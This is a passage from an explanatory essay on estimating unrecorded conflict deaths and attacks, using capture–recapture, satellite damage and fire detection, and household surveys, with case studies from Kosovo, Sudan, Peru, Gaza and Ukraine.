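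Nowcasting can't recover events that never enter the dataset, because F(d) covers only those that eventually do. If r is the chance that an event ever enters the dataset, the share of all events on record after d weeks is r × F(d). Researchers can estimate F(d) from old downloads, but not r. In the blackout example, only 40 of 200 deaths are ever recorded. If 20 of them appear in the first week and F(1) is 50%, the nowcast will be 40, which matches the final record but leaves out the 160 deaths that were never recorded.

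A nowcast's correction may be smallest where the most events are missing. Razakason and colleagues found that events appeared faster in countries where journalists censor themselves more. They cautiously suggest that self-censorship may keep some events from ever being reported, while freer media publish them after taking time to check and edit. If so, a nowcast would treat recent data from a country with more self-censorship as nearly complete and add very little to it.

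## Can overlapping lists reveal deaths that no list recorded?

Unlike a nowcast, a comparison of two lists that different people compiled separately can indicate roughly how many deaths neither list recorded. If the lists share most of their names, they probably missed few deaths. If they share hardly any, each probably includes only a small part of the total.

Estimating the missing deaths from this overlap is called multiple systems estimation, or capture–recapture. Biologists developed it for animals they couldn't count directly. They caught some fish, marked them, put them back and checked how many marked fish turned up in the next catch. The same reasoning applies to any population that observers see only in part, including the faults in an AI system that two teams test.

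### From two lists to a total

Suppose N people died. List 1 names n₁ of them, list 2 names n₂, and m people are on both. If the people on list 2 were no more or less likely than anyone else to be on list 1, then list 1 should cover the same share of list 2 as it does of all deaths:

m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose a human rights group has 300 names and a hospital has 200, with 30 on both lists. The group has 15% of the hospital's names, so it presumably has 15% of all the dead, which puts the estimated total at 2,000. The two lists contain 470 different names, leaving an estimated 1,530 deaths on neither. The 15% is an estimate of the group's reporting probability, which could not be calculated from the group's list alone.

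Even if the assumptions hold, chance could easily have made the number of shared names anything from about 21 to 39 instead of 30, which would change the estimated total to anything from about 2,900 to 1,500.

A link between the lists can cause a much larger error. Suppose 4,000 people died. Unconnected lists of this size would share about 15 names (300 × 200 ÷ 4,000). But if the hospital passes names to the group, or the same relatives report to both, a person on one list is more likely to be on the other. If that doubles the overlap to 30, the formula still gives 2,000, half the true toll. The estimate can also be too high. If only 1,000 people died, unconnected lists would share about 60 names, but if the group works mainly in places without a hospital, the lists might share only 30. The estimate would again be 2,000, twice the true toll.

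*Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges that its lists may not have been independent, because two of the organisations behind them had consulted social media.

### What the formula assumes

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) gives four assumptions behind the two-list formula. These include independence between the lists and a closed population, which for deaths mostly means that both lists cover the same place and period.

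The estimate also depends on correct matching. If the analysts miss 10 of the 30 shared names because the spellings differ, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. If they instead wrongly match 10 pairs of different people, it falls to 1,500.

The last assumption is that every death has the same chance of entering a given list. It rarely holds, because some killings attract attention from everyone who keeps a list while others stay hidden. Take a region where each of two lists records half of the deaths in the city but only a tenth of those in the countryside, and where the lists are otherwise unconnected:

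| | True deaths | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Countryside | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Combined | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 260 | 1,385 |

The combined estimate is too low because city deaths dominate both lists, which makes the overlap too large. Estimating deaths separately for the city and the countryside solves the problem. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a more flexible version of this idea. Its method requires two of the lists to be independent only among people with the same recorded traits, such as region.

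Such adjustments cannot account for deaths that had no chance of entering any list. If gunmen kill everyone in a hamlet and nobody outside knows who lived there, those deaths add nothing to either list or to the overlap.

### What a third list adds

With three lists, analysts no longer have to assume that each pair is independent. They can measure how strongly two lists are associated among the people on the third list, then assume the association is equally strong among everyone else.

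Let n₁₁₁ be the number of people on all three lists, n₁₁₀ the number on the first two but not the third, and so on. The number on no list is n₀₀₀. The assumption is that

(n₁₁₁ × n₀₀₁) ÷ (n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁) = (n₁₁₀ × n₀₀₀) ÷ (n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀).

Each side is an odds ratio, which equals 1 if lists 1 and 2 are unconnected and exceeds 1 if people on one tend to be on the other. The left side covers people on list 3 and the right side covers people who are not on it. Everything except n₀₀₀ is known, so

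n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) ÷ (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁).

Statisticians call this the assumption of no highest-order interaction. It is weaker than independence, but analysts can't test it with the lists because they would need n₀₀₀, the number of deaths that no list recorded. They could set n₀₀₀ to any number, from zero to a million, without changing how well the model fits the seven groups that appear in the lists. Longer lists would allow more precise estimates of those seven groups, but would still include no one from the eighth.

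*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption chosen. It uses four lists that together recorded 4,400 civilian deaths in Kosovo between March and June 1999. Three came from interviews with refugees by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the fourth came from exhumations. The Bar Association's list had 1,528 names and Human Rights Watch's had 685, with 108 in common. If these two lists are independent, the two-list formula gives a total of 9,691 deaths. Assuming no highest-order interaction among all four lists instead gives 16,941.

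Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower estimate because both organisations interviewed refugees in much the same places, and neither tried to include or avoid the other's witnesses. The assumption about four lists, by contrast, concerns ratios of odds ratios, and few people could judge whether it is plausible. The researchers admit that Human Rights Watch chose interview sites partly from reports of abuses, which could have linked the lists. A fairly strong link would raise the lower estimate to about 12,900.

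Evidence from outside the lists also favours a lower figure. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nearly complete *Kosovo Memory Book* has 13,517 deaths for the whole war. That total is hard to reconcile with almost 17,000 civilian deaths in three months of it. But few wars have such a book, and analysts would hardly need to estimate deaths from overlapping lists if they did. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts should not publish an estimate from a set of lists if they cannot justify an identifying assumption for those lists.

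### Khartoum

In *War-time mortality in Sudan*, Maysoon Dahab and colleagues estimated deaths in Khartoum State over the war's first 14 months, from April 2023 to June 2024. The war had largely stopped official death registration, so they compiled three lists. One came from a survey they shared publicly on social media, another from a survey people passed on through private networks, and the third from obituaries on about 150 social media pages. After removing duplicates, they had 2,718 people who had died in Khartoum, 1,367 of them from violence. Judging by the size of each list, at most 185 of the 2,718 were on more than one.

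Matching the names was difficult because Sudanese names are usually chains of the father's, grandfather's and earlier forefathers' names, many records were incomplete, and names such as Mohamed and Ahmed are very common. The researchers scored each possible match from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (certain) and checked the scores by hand. They then ran the analysis 1,000 times, each time counting a doubtful pair as one person with a probability that depended on its score.

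Dahab and colleagues also averaged several models in each run. Three lists form three pairs, and a model can include or omit a link between the lists in each pair, which gives eight models. They dropped any model that estimated more than 100 times as many unlisted deaths as listed ones. They weighted the rest by AIC, a standard measure that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. The models also allowed for the month and cause of death and for how often the person had been reported.

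The resulting estimates were 61,202 deaths from all causes (95% interval: 22,286 to 209,151) and 26,024 deaths from violence (12,571 to 58,704).

These intervals are wide mainly because few people were on more than one list, so each doubtful match greatly affects the estimate. When Dahab and colleagues used fixed cut-offs for matching instead, the estimate for all causes ranged from 21,000 to 211,000. Within the range of cut-offs they found most plausible, that estimate was fairly stable, but the estimate for violent deaths ranged from about 7,000 to 26,000. ACLED had recorded 20,178 violent deaths in the whole country, so the study's best-known finding, that Khartoum alone had more, depends on how strict the matching was.

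The averaging adds uncertainty that the intervals may not fully show. The model with all three links between lists assumes only that there is no highest-order interaction, but the researchers always dropped it because its results were so extreme. Every remaining model assumed that at least one pair of lists was unconnected. AIC can show which of these models best fits the data on recorded people, but it can't show which one correctly estimates how many people are missing from every list.

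Dahab told Radio Dabanga, in *Sudan researcher*, that the true toll is probably towards the upper end of the interval. There are good reasons to suspect an undercount: the surveys reached few poorly connected people, some families may have feared reprisals, and the study did not ask about missing people. But overlooked matches between lists would have made the estimate too high, so it isn't certain whether the estimate is too low or too high overall.

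Children under 15 made up only 1.6% of the deaths recorded in the public survey, 3.5% in the private one and 5.0% in the obituaries. Many women and children had fled Khartoum, but Dahab and colleagues still consider these shares implausibly low. Capture–recapture is bad at correcting this kind of gap. If two independent lists each included 20% of adult deaths and 2% of child deaths, they would share 4% of the adult deaths but only 0.04% of the child deaths. The overlap would then include too few children to estimate reliably how many had died.

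LSHTM's press release, *'Invisible and severe' death toll of Sudan conflict revealed*, reported that over 90% of deaths in Khartoum "went unrecorded". The study itself estimated only that 95% of all deaths, and 93% of violent ones, were missing from the three lists its researchers compiled. A family, a burial site or ACLED may still have recorded many of them. Treating the remaining 7% of violent deaths as ACLED's reporting probability for Khartoum would therefore be a serious mistake. The 95% also depends on the estimated total number of deaths, and the study's interval for that total implies a range of about 86% to 98%. The study ended before the RSF took El Fasher, so it can't help settle Sudan's death toll for 2025.

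### Peru

The dispute in Peru was about how many people had died and who had killed the most. Maoist guerrillas called the Shining Path fought the state from 1980 to 2000. In 2003, the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission combined its own records with five other databases and estimated that about 69,000 people had died. It concluded that the Shining Path had killed more people than the state had.

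The other databases rarely included killings by the Shining Path, so there was little overlap from which to estimate their number. The commission's analysts therefore pooled perpetrators, estimated the combined totals and worked out the Shining Path's share from those.

The economist Silvio Rendón objected to this indirect method, arguing that pooling the perpetrators had distorted the commission's results. Rendón had already proposed a different model in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (2012), using about 25,000 deaths from the commission's data. In a 2019 article, which PoliSciData summarises, Rendón estimated each perpetrator's killings directly and found about 48,000 deaths in total, with the state responsible for a much larger share.

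Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had worked on the original estimate, published a refutation the same year. HRDAG's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* summarises it. They showed that Rendón had estimated fewer killings by the Shining Path than were already on record, which is impossible and was their most damaging point. They also found a subtle selection bias in his method.

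This is a strong objection to Rendón's figure for the Shining Path, but it doesn't show that the commission's figure was right. Manrique-Vallier and Ball said they were defending only the choice of method, not the original results.

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont later revised their earlier estimate in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019), using newer models and adding a seventh list, which the government had published in 2006. They estimated about 58,000 deaths, roughly midway between the two earlier figures, and again found that the Shining Path had killed more people than the state.

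The newer models sort victims into hidden groups and assume that the lists are independent within each group. This is a sensible way to allow for people's different chances of being listed. But Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that the lists determine the answer only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so seven lists allow at most three groups. Models of the type used for Peru allow more groups than that, and nobody can then say exactly which identifying assumption produced the estimate. The finding about the Shining Path held up with a new list and a new method, which is some evidence for it, though the same analysts were involved both times.

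### Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used much longer lists than the Khartoum study. The lists covered deaths from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Gaza's health ministry supplied one list of 22,347 names from hospitals and one of 7,581 names that people had reported through its online survey. The researchers collected a third list of 3,190 names from obituaries on social media. Together the lists named 29,271 different people.

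Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's official count, including unidentified bodies, was 37,877, 41% below the estimate. News reports often got this comparison wrong. *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll 40% higher than recorded* (Lawler, 2025) reversed the comparison, since the estimate was 70% higher than the official count.

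The overlaps, which Dulce Rubio and colleagues set out in their reanalysis, allow a simple check. If every pair of lists were independent and everyone had an equal chance of entering each list, the two-list formula would give about the same total for each pair:

| Pair of lists | Names on both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and ministry survey | 2,126 | 79,700 |
| Hospitals and obituaries | 1,370 | 52,000 |
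| Ministry survey and obituaries | 548 | 44,100 |

The totals are far apart, so those assumptions can't all be true. The three-list formula, which allows for links between pairs of lists, gives about 35,400 unlisted deaths and a total of 64,700, very close to the published estimate. Anyone who accepts the assumption of no highest-order interaction can therefore get nearly the same answer by hand.

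Spagat and colleagues object that two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the estimate was not independent of official figures. Critics accuse the ministry of inflating the toll, and if its lists contained false deaths, capture–recapture would multiply them. A shared source can also make two lists dependent, which would normally make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But the two ministry lists give the highest of the three pairwise estimates. Perhaps families used the survey mainly to report people whom the hospitals had not registered, which would make that pair's estimate too high.

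Dulce Rubio and colleagues raise a more technical objection, which also applies to the Khartoum study. Jamaluddine and colleagues averaged models that made different assumptions about which lists were linked. At most one of those assumptions can be correct, so the average has no clear justification. Spagat and colleagues note that the intervals of the plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths.

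Dulce Rubio and colleagues therefore assumed only that there was no highest-order interaction. They also changed how they handled missing ages and dates, which were a problem almost entirely among people who appeared only in obituaries. Their estimate was 59,441 deaths, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. They describe this as about 26% above the official count, but it is 57% above according to their own figures. A simpler version of their method gave 65,294 deaths, so technical choices can change the estimate by several thousand even when the lists and the identifying assumption stay the same.

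JNS's *‘Evidence of bias’ in journal piece on Gaza war deaths, scholars say* reports a letter to the *Lancet* from the anaesthetist Joel Zivot and colleagues. They accused the study of bias and argued, correctly, that a death rate can't show whether a war is lawful, but that doesn't affect the number of deaths. They also suspected that some of the older people on the lists had died of age-related conditions rather than injuries. This objection bears on the estimate, and Lawler reports that the researchers had acknowledged a version of it, since hospital records don't always give a cause of death. The study may also have undercounted deaths, because it left out missing people, including an estimated 10,000 under the rubble.

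Spagat and colleagues provided a check that did not use the lists. They surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza around the new year of 2025 and asked what had happened to each member since the war began. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count for that period was 35% below their estimate, similar to the 41% shortfall estimated by capture–recapture.

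Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* reports a letter from Sergio DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin questioning this survey's methods. In The Jewish Chronicle, Zlochin points out that one team carried out about 8% of the interviews but recorded a quarter of the violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues reply that the team worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without that team, their estimate falls to 64,100, still about 31% above the ministry's count. Zlochin would also exclude a second unusual team, which he calculates would bring the remaining gap within the margin of error.

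Two very different methods suggest that the ministry missed a substantial number of deaths, and both would be wrong only if they had separate errors in the same direction. It is much less certain whether the ministry missed a quarter of the deaths or two-fifths.

### From people to attacks

Conflict forecasters need to know how many attacks went unrecorded, and they can estimate this by treating news sources as lists and attacks as the entries. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* explains this use of mark and recapture, which Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed. If one news agency reports 60 attacks, another reports 40 and both report the same 24, the formula estimates a total of 100, including another 24 that neither reported. Researchers can also estimate small and large attacks separately, which helps because large ones tend to appear in every source.

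Attacks are harder to match than people because they have no names. Two reports may place the same raid in different villages on different days, and an analyst who fails to match them will count the attack twice and underestimate the overlap between the lists. News agencies also pick up each other's stories, which makes the overlap too large.

Scott Cook and colleagues adapted the two-source idea to data that record only whether an event occurred in a given place and period. Let π be the chance that an attack happened in a district-month, and let r₁ and r₂ be the chances that each source reports it. If neither source invents attacks and they report independently, then

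chance that both report an attack = π × r₁ × r₂

chance that only source 1 does = π × r₁ × (1 − r₂)

chance that neither does = (1 − π) + π × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂).

A zero can mean either that no attack happened or that both sources missed one, and the last line separates these two cases. Suppose the two agencies' reports cover 1,000 district-months, with no more than one attack in each. Then π is 10%, r₁ is 60% and r₂ is 40%. Neither agency reported an attack in 924 district-months, but the model implies that attacks took place in 24 of them, so each zero has about a 2.6% chance of being wrong.

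Cook and colleagues also let π, r₁ and r₂ depend on different features of the place. This could help with disputes such as whether mobile phones in Africa increase violence or only the reporting of it. A researcher could include phone coverage as a possible cause of both. If phones only increase reporting, each source should record more of the attacks found in the other where there is coverage, while the estimated number of actual attacks stays the same.

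That would be a better test than sorting attacks by death toll, but it still assumes that the sources are independent once the model has adjusted for the recorded features. The size of an attack could easily break this assumption. Both agencies are likely to cover a massacre and ignore a killing on a remote road, and the model can't adjust for the death toll of an attack that neither reported. The overlap would then be larger than independent sources would produce, and the model would treat too many of the zeros as peace.

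Estimating missing deaths requires estimating how many people died in each unrecorded attack, as well as how many attacks went unrecorded. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) models the number of incidents at sea together with the number of deaths in each, because smaller incidents are more likely to go unrecorded. Suppose that in the earlier region with 200 small attacks and 20 massacres, each small attack killed 4 people and each massacre killed 50. The 78 recorded attacks would average 14.6 deaths each. Applying that average to the 142 unrecorded attacks would give about 2,075 missing deaths, when the true number is 660.

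Even a good estimate of this kind is only a total for a region or period. An analyst could use it to get the true share of positive cases, which is needed to calculate a forecaster's precision, or the regional totals for weighting the forecaster's recall. But the analyst couldn't use it to check a particular warning, because it doesn't show which villages the missing attacks hit.

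## Can satellites and surveys supply the missing labels?

Overlapping lists give at best a total for a region. To label one village in one month, analysts need an observation made there at the time, and satellites pass over every village whether or not a journalist can reach it. Each image has an exact time and location, so analysts can tell a month with no usable image from a month in which nothing changed. They can't make the equivalent distinction with conflict event datasets.

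Satellite images can show damage, but analysts have to infer an attack from the damage, and deaths from the attack. In household surveys, researchers ask about deaths directly, but only in a sample of homes.

### Destroyed buildings

Analysts have traditionally found destroyed buildings by inspecting photographs with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, put the price of recent high-resolution images at about $25 to $50 per square kilometre, so covering the Gaza Strip 28 times would cost up to $511,000. Cloud can hide the ground, and older images of a war zone may not exist for the dates an analyst needs.

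A method developed at two Munich universities (LMU and TUM) uses free radar images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, and the method needs one image every 12 days. It compares each image with the previous one and scores their similarity at each spot, called coherence, from 0 to 1. An intact building reflects radar in much the same way each time, but rubble reflects it differently, so coherence drops in the period when the building falls.

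Coherence also fluctuates for harmless reasons. For each 10-metre square, the method fits a trend to the past changes in coherence and estimates how far that square normally strays from it, using statistics that a few extreme values barely affect. It then calculates

p = Φ(r ÷ σ),

where r is the latest deviation from the trend, σ is the normal size of such deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. A drop three times the normal size gives p = 0.001, meaning that ordinary fluctuation would produce one that large about once in 1,000 periods.

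A building usually covers several squares, so the method combines their p-values with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest ones. Two equally weighted squares with p-values of 0.001 and 0.5 give 0.002, so a building that has half collapsed can still count as destroyed. The user then chooses a threshold below which the method flags a building. The results for whole buildings were:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
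|---|---|---|
| Beirut port explosion, 2020 | 86% | 95% |
| Mariupol, 2022, threshold from Beirut | 80% | 43% |
| Mariupol, 2022, threshold tuned on Mariupol | 69% | 62% |

The Beirut result rests on only 22 destroyed buildings, many of them large and easy to classify. The second row is the best guide to a new war, because tuning the threshold on Mariupol required labels from that city. As Racek and colleagues say, the method needs no labelled training data, but without local labels it missed more than half of the destroyed buildings in that test.

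The precision figures also depend on the share of destroyed buildings in the tests, which was 1%. With the error rates in the second row, precision would fall to about 28% in an area where war had destroyed one building in 1,000. Racek and colleagues therefore advise against using the method to find a few destroyed buildings scattered over a wide area, which is the kind of damage many village raids leave. Snow, floods and repairs can also cause false alarms. The method takes its building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, so it can't flag a hut that nobody has mapped.

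Racek and colleagues' method estimated that the war had destroyed 10.7% of buildings in Gaza by late March 2024. The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, used high-resolution photographs and put the figure at 15.4% a few days later. Racek and colleagues had chosen a cautious threshold, which may partly explain their lower estimate. UNOSAT's labels are also people's interpretations of images, and nobody had checked the labels in the Mariupol data on the ground, so some of the disagreement in such comparisons may come from errors in the labels.

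### Burned villages

Arson is easier to spot in remote places because it produces heat. The VIIRS sensors on American weather satellites detect fires in squares 375 metres across, and the data are free. Naghizadeh (2025), in *What We Don't See*, used unusual fire patterns as leads, then looked for scorch marks and damaged buildings in satellite images of the same places.

Naghizadeh applied this to two outbreaks of violence between communities, a type of conflict that civil wars often push out of the news. The outbreaks were in southern Ethiopia, including the Konso Zone, in November 2020 and in Cameroon's Far North Region in December 2021. The search found 14 destroyed settlements in Ethiopia and 28 in Cameroon, most of them previously unreported. For one town in the Konso Zone, the fire data also suggested a date, 17 November.

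These labels, which the media-based record lacked, give places and approximate dates that a forecaster could use. They don't show how many people died in each settlement, or whether the residents had already fled. Naghizadeh also searched during known outbreaks, when a burned village is probably the result of an attack. Elsewhere, farmers burning fields would produce many false leads. Nobody knows how many attacked settlements the search missed, so the 42 are a minimum.

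A fire can also reveal an attack without showing what kind of attack it was. In February 2021, during a communications blackout in Ethiopia's Tigray region, the research group Vigil Monitor noticed a single fire in NASA's data, on a road through the village of Adi Chilo. According to XCEPT's *How can researchers better navigate the profits and perils*, the group requested a satellite image, which showed burnt vehicles, houses and food stocks. At first these looked like battle damage, but an attack on civilians could leave the same ruins, and UCDP would categorize the two differently.

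Other methods partly make up for the weaknesses of heat sensors, which can miss a fire under cloud or one that burns out between passes. Ren, Calef and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Detectability of Conflict* that radar could detect razed Rohingya villages in Myanmar through cloud. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes a system that found fires and burn scars in Sudan within about 24 to 30 hours in good conditions. The system used 3-metre commercial images, so wider use would again cost money.

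### Combining damage with reported deaths

Sticher, Bara and colleagues at the University of Zurich, ETH Zurich and other institutions tried two ways of combining satellite data with media-based data in Myanmar and Ukraine, to see what conflict researchers gain from using both. Their paper, *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data*, was published in *Nature* in September 2026.

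The first approach was to use one source to add details that the other lacks. For 281 deaths, 13% of the total during the worst two weeks of the Myanmar government's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, UCDP knew only that they had occurred in Rakhine State. Sticher and colleagues checked images for burned buildings where VIIRS had detected fires within 500 metres of settlements. They found burned buildings only in three townships, where UCDP had already located other killings, and inferred that the 281 people had probably died in the same area.

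This inference holds only if the attackers burned homes wherever they killed people. Investigators' accounts of the campaign support that pattern, but a massacre by gunfire alone in another township would have left no heat to detect. The method also improves location data only for deaths that someone had reported, and doesn't find unreported ones.

The second approach kept the sources separate and compared them over time. In the two worst-hit townships, UCDP recorded killings only in the campaign's first week. UNOSAT's images showed that the destruction went on for at least six months, as the government bulldozed burned villages and cleared vegetation. A forecasting model trained only on deaths would have treated the campaign as over after the first week.

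The evidence that destruction continued is much stronger than the evidence that killing stopped. Sticher and colleagues entered zero deaths for every township and period without a recorded event, and they left out over half of UCDP's events because their locations were too vague. ACLED's data showed the same pattern, but ACLED also depends on people who can report what they saw, and hundreds of thousands of such people had fled. The researchers point out that violence can reduce reporting in this way.

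In Ukraine, Sticher and colleagues combined radar data on damaged buildings with maps of territorial control. Between May 2022 and October 2023, 70.5% of the populated areas that Russia captured had new building damage in the month they changed hands, compared with 43.9% of those that Ukraine retook. They attribute this gap to a difference in how the two armies fight. That probably explains at least part of it, but radar data can't show whose shells hit a building, and the defenders were firing too.

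Their comparison of two Ukrainian cities shows why analysts can't estimate deaths from damage alone. Russian forces devastated both Mariupol and Sievierodonetsk, but a much larger share of Mariupol's population died. Russian forces had almost surrounded Mariupol within a week of the invasion, before many residents could leave, whereas only 10–15% of Sievierodonetsk's pre-war population remained when the violence there peaked. A model that learned the number of deaths per ruined building in one city would be badly wrong in the other.

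Sticher and colleagues also propose training AI models on text and images together, so that patterns from well-documented wars could help identify violence in poorly documented ones. Nobody had yet applied such models to conflict research. They might help, but they would need testing in the places with the fewest labels. The researchers also warn that the models could amplify existing biases in ways that are hard to see.

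### Reading the images of El Fasher

After the RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025, analysts at Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab looked for bodies by comparing new high-resolution images of the city with older ones. They reported clusters of new objects about the size of human bodies, some of them near vehicles or reddish patches on the ground.

In a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, an adult lying down is about six pixels long and two wide. A roll of bedding could look the same, so one such object is weak evidence of a body. The evidence is much stronger when many of these objects appear together just after gunmen arrive, in places where survivors describe killings.

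The lab's estimate of at least 60,000 deaths depends heavily on survivors' reports and other material, and can't have come from counting these objects. Images don't show people killed indoors, bodies in a pile hide one another, and the killers may bury or burn the dead before the next clear image. The images are still good evidence that mass killing took place, and of where some of it happened.

One way to get a number from such material is by subtraction. Suppose 200,000 people were in a besieged city when it fell, 90,000 reached other towns and 50,000 are still in the city. That leaves 60,000 missing, some of whom may be prisoners or in hiding. If the city held only 180,000 people, 10% fewer, the number missing falls by a third, to 40,000. The result is sensitive because it is a small difference between large numbers, all of which are hard to measure in a siege. These figures are invented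 and don't reconstruct Yale's calculation, but any estimate that relies on who is missing has the same weakness.

### Asking households about their dead

A mortality survey estimates deaths without inferring them from damage, and it can capture deaths that no reporter heard about. Interviewers visit a random sample of households, list everyone who lived there at the start of the war and ask what happened to each person. Suppose they visit 2,000 households in a region of a million people and find that 300 of the 10,000 people on their lists have died violently. That is 3%, which implies 30,000 violent deaths in the region.

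If the deaths were independent, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 11% (1.96 ÷ √300). But one shell can kill several members of a family, and interviewers usually visit groups of neighbouring homes to save travel. If this clustering doubles the variance, the margin grows by a factor of √2, to about 16%. The Gaza survey by Spagat and colleagues, which was the same size, had a margin of about 15%.

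That margin covers only random sampling error. The estimate will also be wrong if the sample contains too many or too few of the hardest-hit places, which was the main issue in the dispute over the Gaza survey's unusual interview team. The team's locations explain how its figures could be accurate, but they don't show whether such places made up the right share of the sample. If those places held only 4% of Gaza's households, instead of the roughly 8% that the team's interviews represented, the estimate would drop from 75,200 violent deaths to about 70,000. Checking this requires an up-to-date count of where people live, which is hard to get when most of them have had to move.

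Household surveys also miss deaths in families with no survivors. If one victim in 20 belonged to such a family, even a perfect sample of living households would find only 95% of the deaths. Surveys can also overcount when families split up. Two brothers in different camps may each list their dead father, and critics of the Gaza survey warned of possible double counting. Strict rules about who belongs to a household reduce this risk, but interviewers have to apply them to households the war has broken up.

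Survey respondents are less likely to forget that a close relative died than to misremember when. A family may report a death from shortly before the war as having happened during it, or give the wrong month. Asking about a period that began with a memorable event helps. Few people in Gaza, for example, would be unsure whether a death came before or after 7 October 2023. Respondents may also conceal a death, for example if the dead person was a fighter and they fear reprisals.

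Some places are too dangerous for interviewers to visit. The Iraq Family Health Survey of 2006–2007 could not reach about 11% of its chosen locations for this reason. Its researchers used Iraq Body Count's list, which relies largely on the media, to help fill in the missing data. This was better than assuming that the missing locations were average, but it brought the media's omissions into an otherwise separate source.

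Surveys also can't supply the labels a forecaster needs. If the 300 deaths in the invented survey were spread over 15 months and 20 districts, the sample would average one death per district-month. Most district-months would have few or no deaths in the sample, even if many people had died there. The survey could test whether a dataset's total is far too low, but not whether a zero for a particular district-month is wrong.

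### When a new source repeats the gap

How much a source adds depends on whether it observes the events that the others miss. Take a city and a rural area with 100 destructive attacks each, where the media report 90 in the city and 30 in the countryside. An analyst can add either radar, which here detects more attacks in the city, or fire data, which detect more in the countryside. The rates are invented, and within each area the sources miss attacks independently:

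| | City | Countryside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media alone | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Radar alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fire data alone | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Media and radar | 98 | 44 | 142 |
| Media and fire data | 93 | 72 | 165 |

Radar detects more attacks than the fire data do, but it adds only 22 to the media's record, while the fire data add 45. With radar, the city still appears more than twice as violent as the countryside, whereas the fire data make the two areas look much more alike, as they should.

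Real radar methods may have this problem. Sticher and colleagues note that houses in remote areas are often small, isolated and surrounded by plants, which makes their destruction harder to detect. The result is a bias towards cities like the media's, but with a different cause. Better images could reduce this bias, but no image will show a killing that leaves no mark on the ground, and the media may miss it too.

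Sources can also overlap because they focus on places that already get attention. Images detailed enough to confirm an attack cost money, so analysts tend to buy them for places where someone already suspects one. They also develop and test detection methods mostly on well-known wars, such as those in Ukraine and Gaza. *Conflict monitoring with VIIRS Nightfire*, which used heat data to follow the fighting in Ukraine, relied on maps of territorial control and UNOSAT's damage assessments. Many conflicts in Africa and the Middle East lack such supporting data or have less intense fighting. HeiGIT (2026), a German geoinformation institute, reports that image coverage also varies between regions.

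Free satellite archives depend less on news coverage. Sentinel-1 has collected radar images worldwide since 2016, including over places that nobody was monitoring at the time, so researchers can re-examine an old war with a better method. They can add a burned village to the record years later if its ruins looked different enough from the intact houses.

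## How can a model be evaluated when some labels will never arrive?

Even with overlapping lists, satellites and surveys, nobody will ever learn what happened in some places, so analysts have to judge a model by the labels they can get. In an invented test set, a model classifies 1,000 village-months as attacked or peaceful. Investigators establish the truth for 600 of them, and the model classified 540 of those correctly, so its accuracy on the labelled cases is 90%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 also depends on the other 400, and the methods for estimating it differ mainly in what they assume about why those labels are missing.

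### Selective labels and verification bias

The labels in the earlier lending examples were selective because the lender's decisions determined which applicants had a label. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, credit Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017.

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors order a biopsy for all 170 flagged patients but for only 83 of the other 830, and find the disease in 2 of those 83. The test caught 80 of the 82 confirmed cases, a recall of 98%, but its true recall is 80%. The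 aid agency that sent monitors only where its model had issued a warning overestimated the model's recall in the same way.

### If the labelled cases are a fair sample

If the 400 labels are missing completely at random, the model's accuracy on the other 600 is a fair estimate, and the only remaining error is chance. Prediction-powered inference tries to reduce that error by using a second model's predictions for every case, labelled or not. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method and its many variants.

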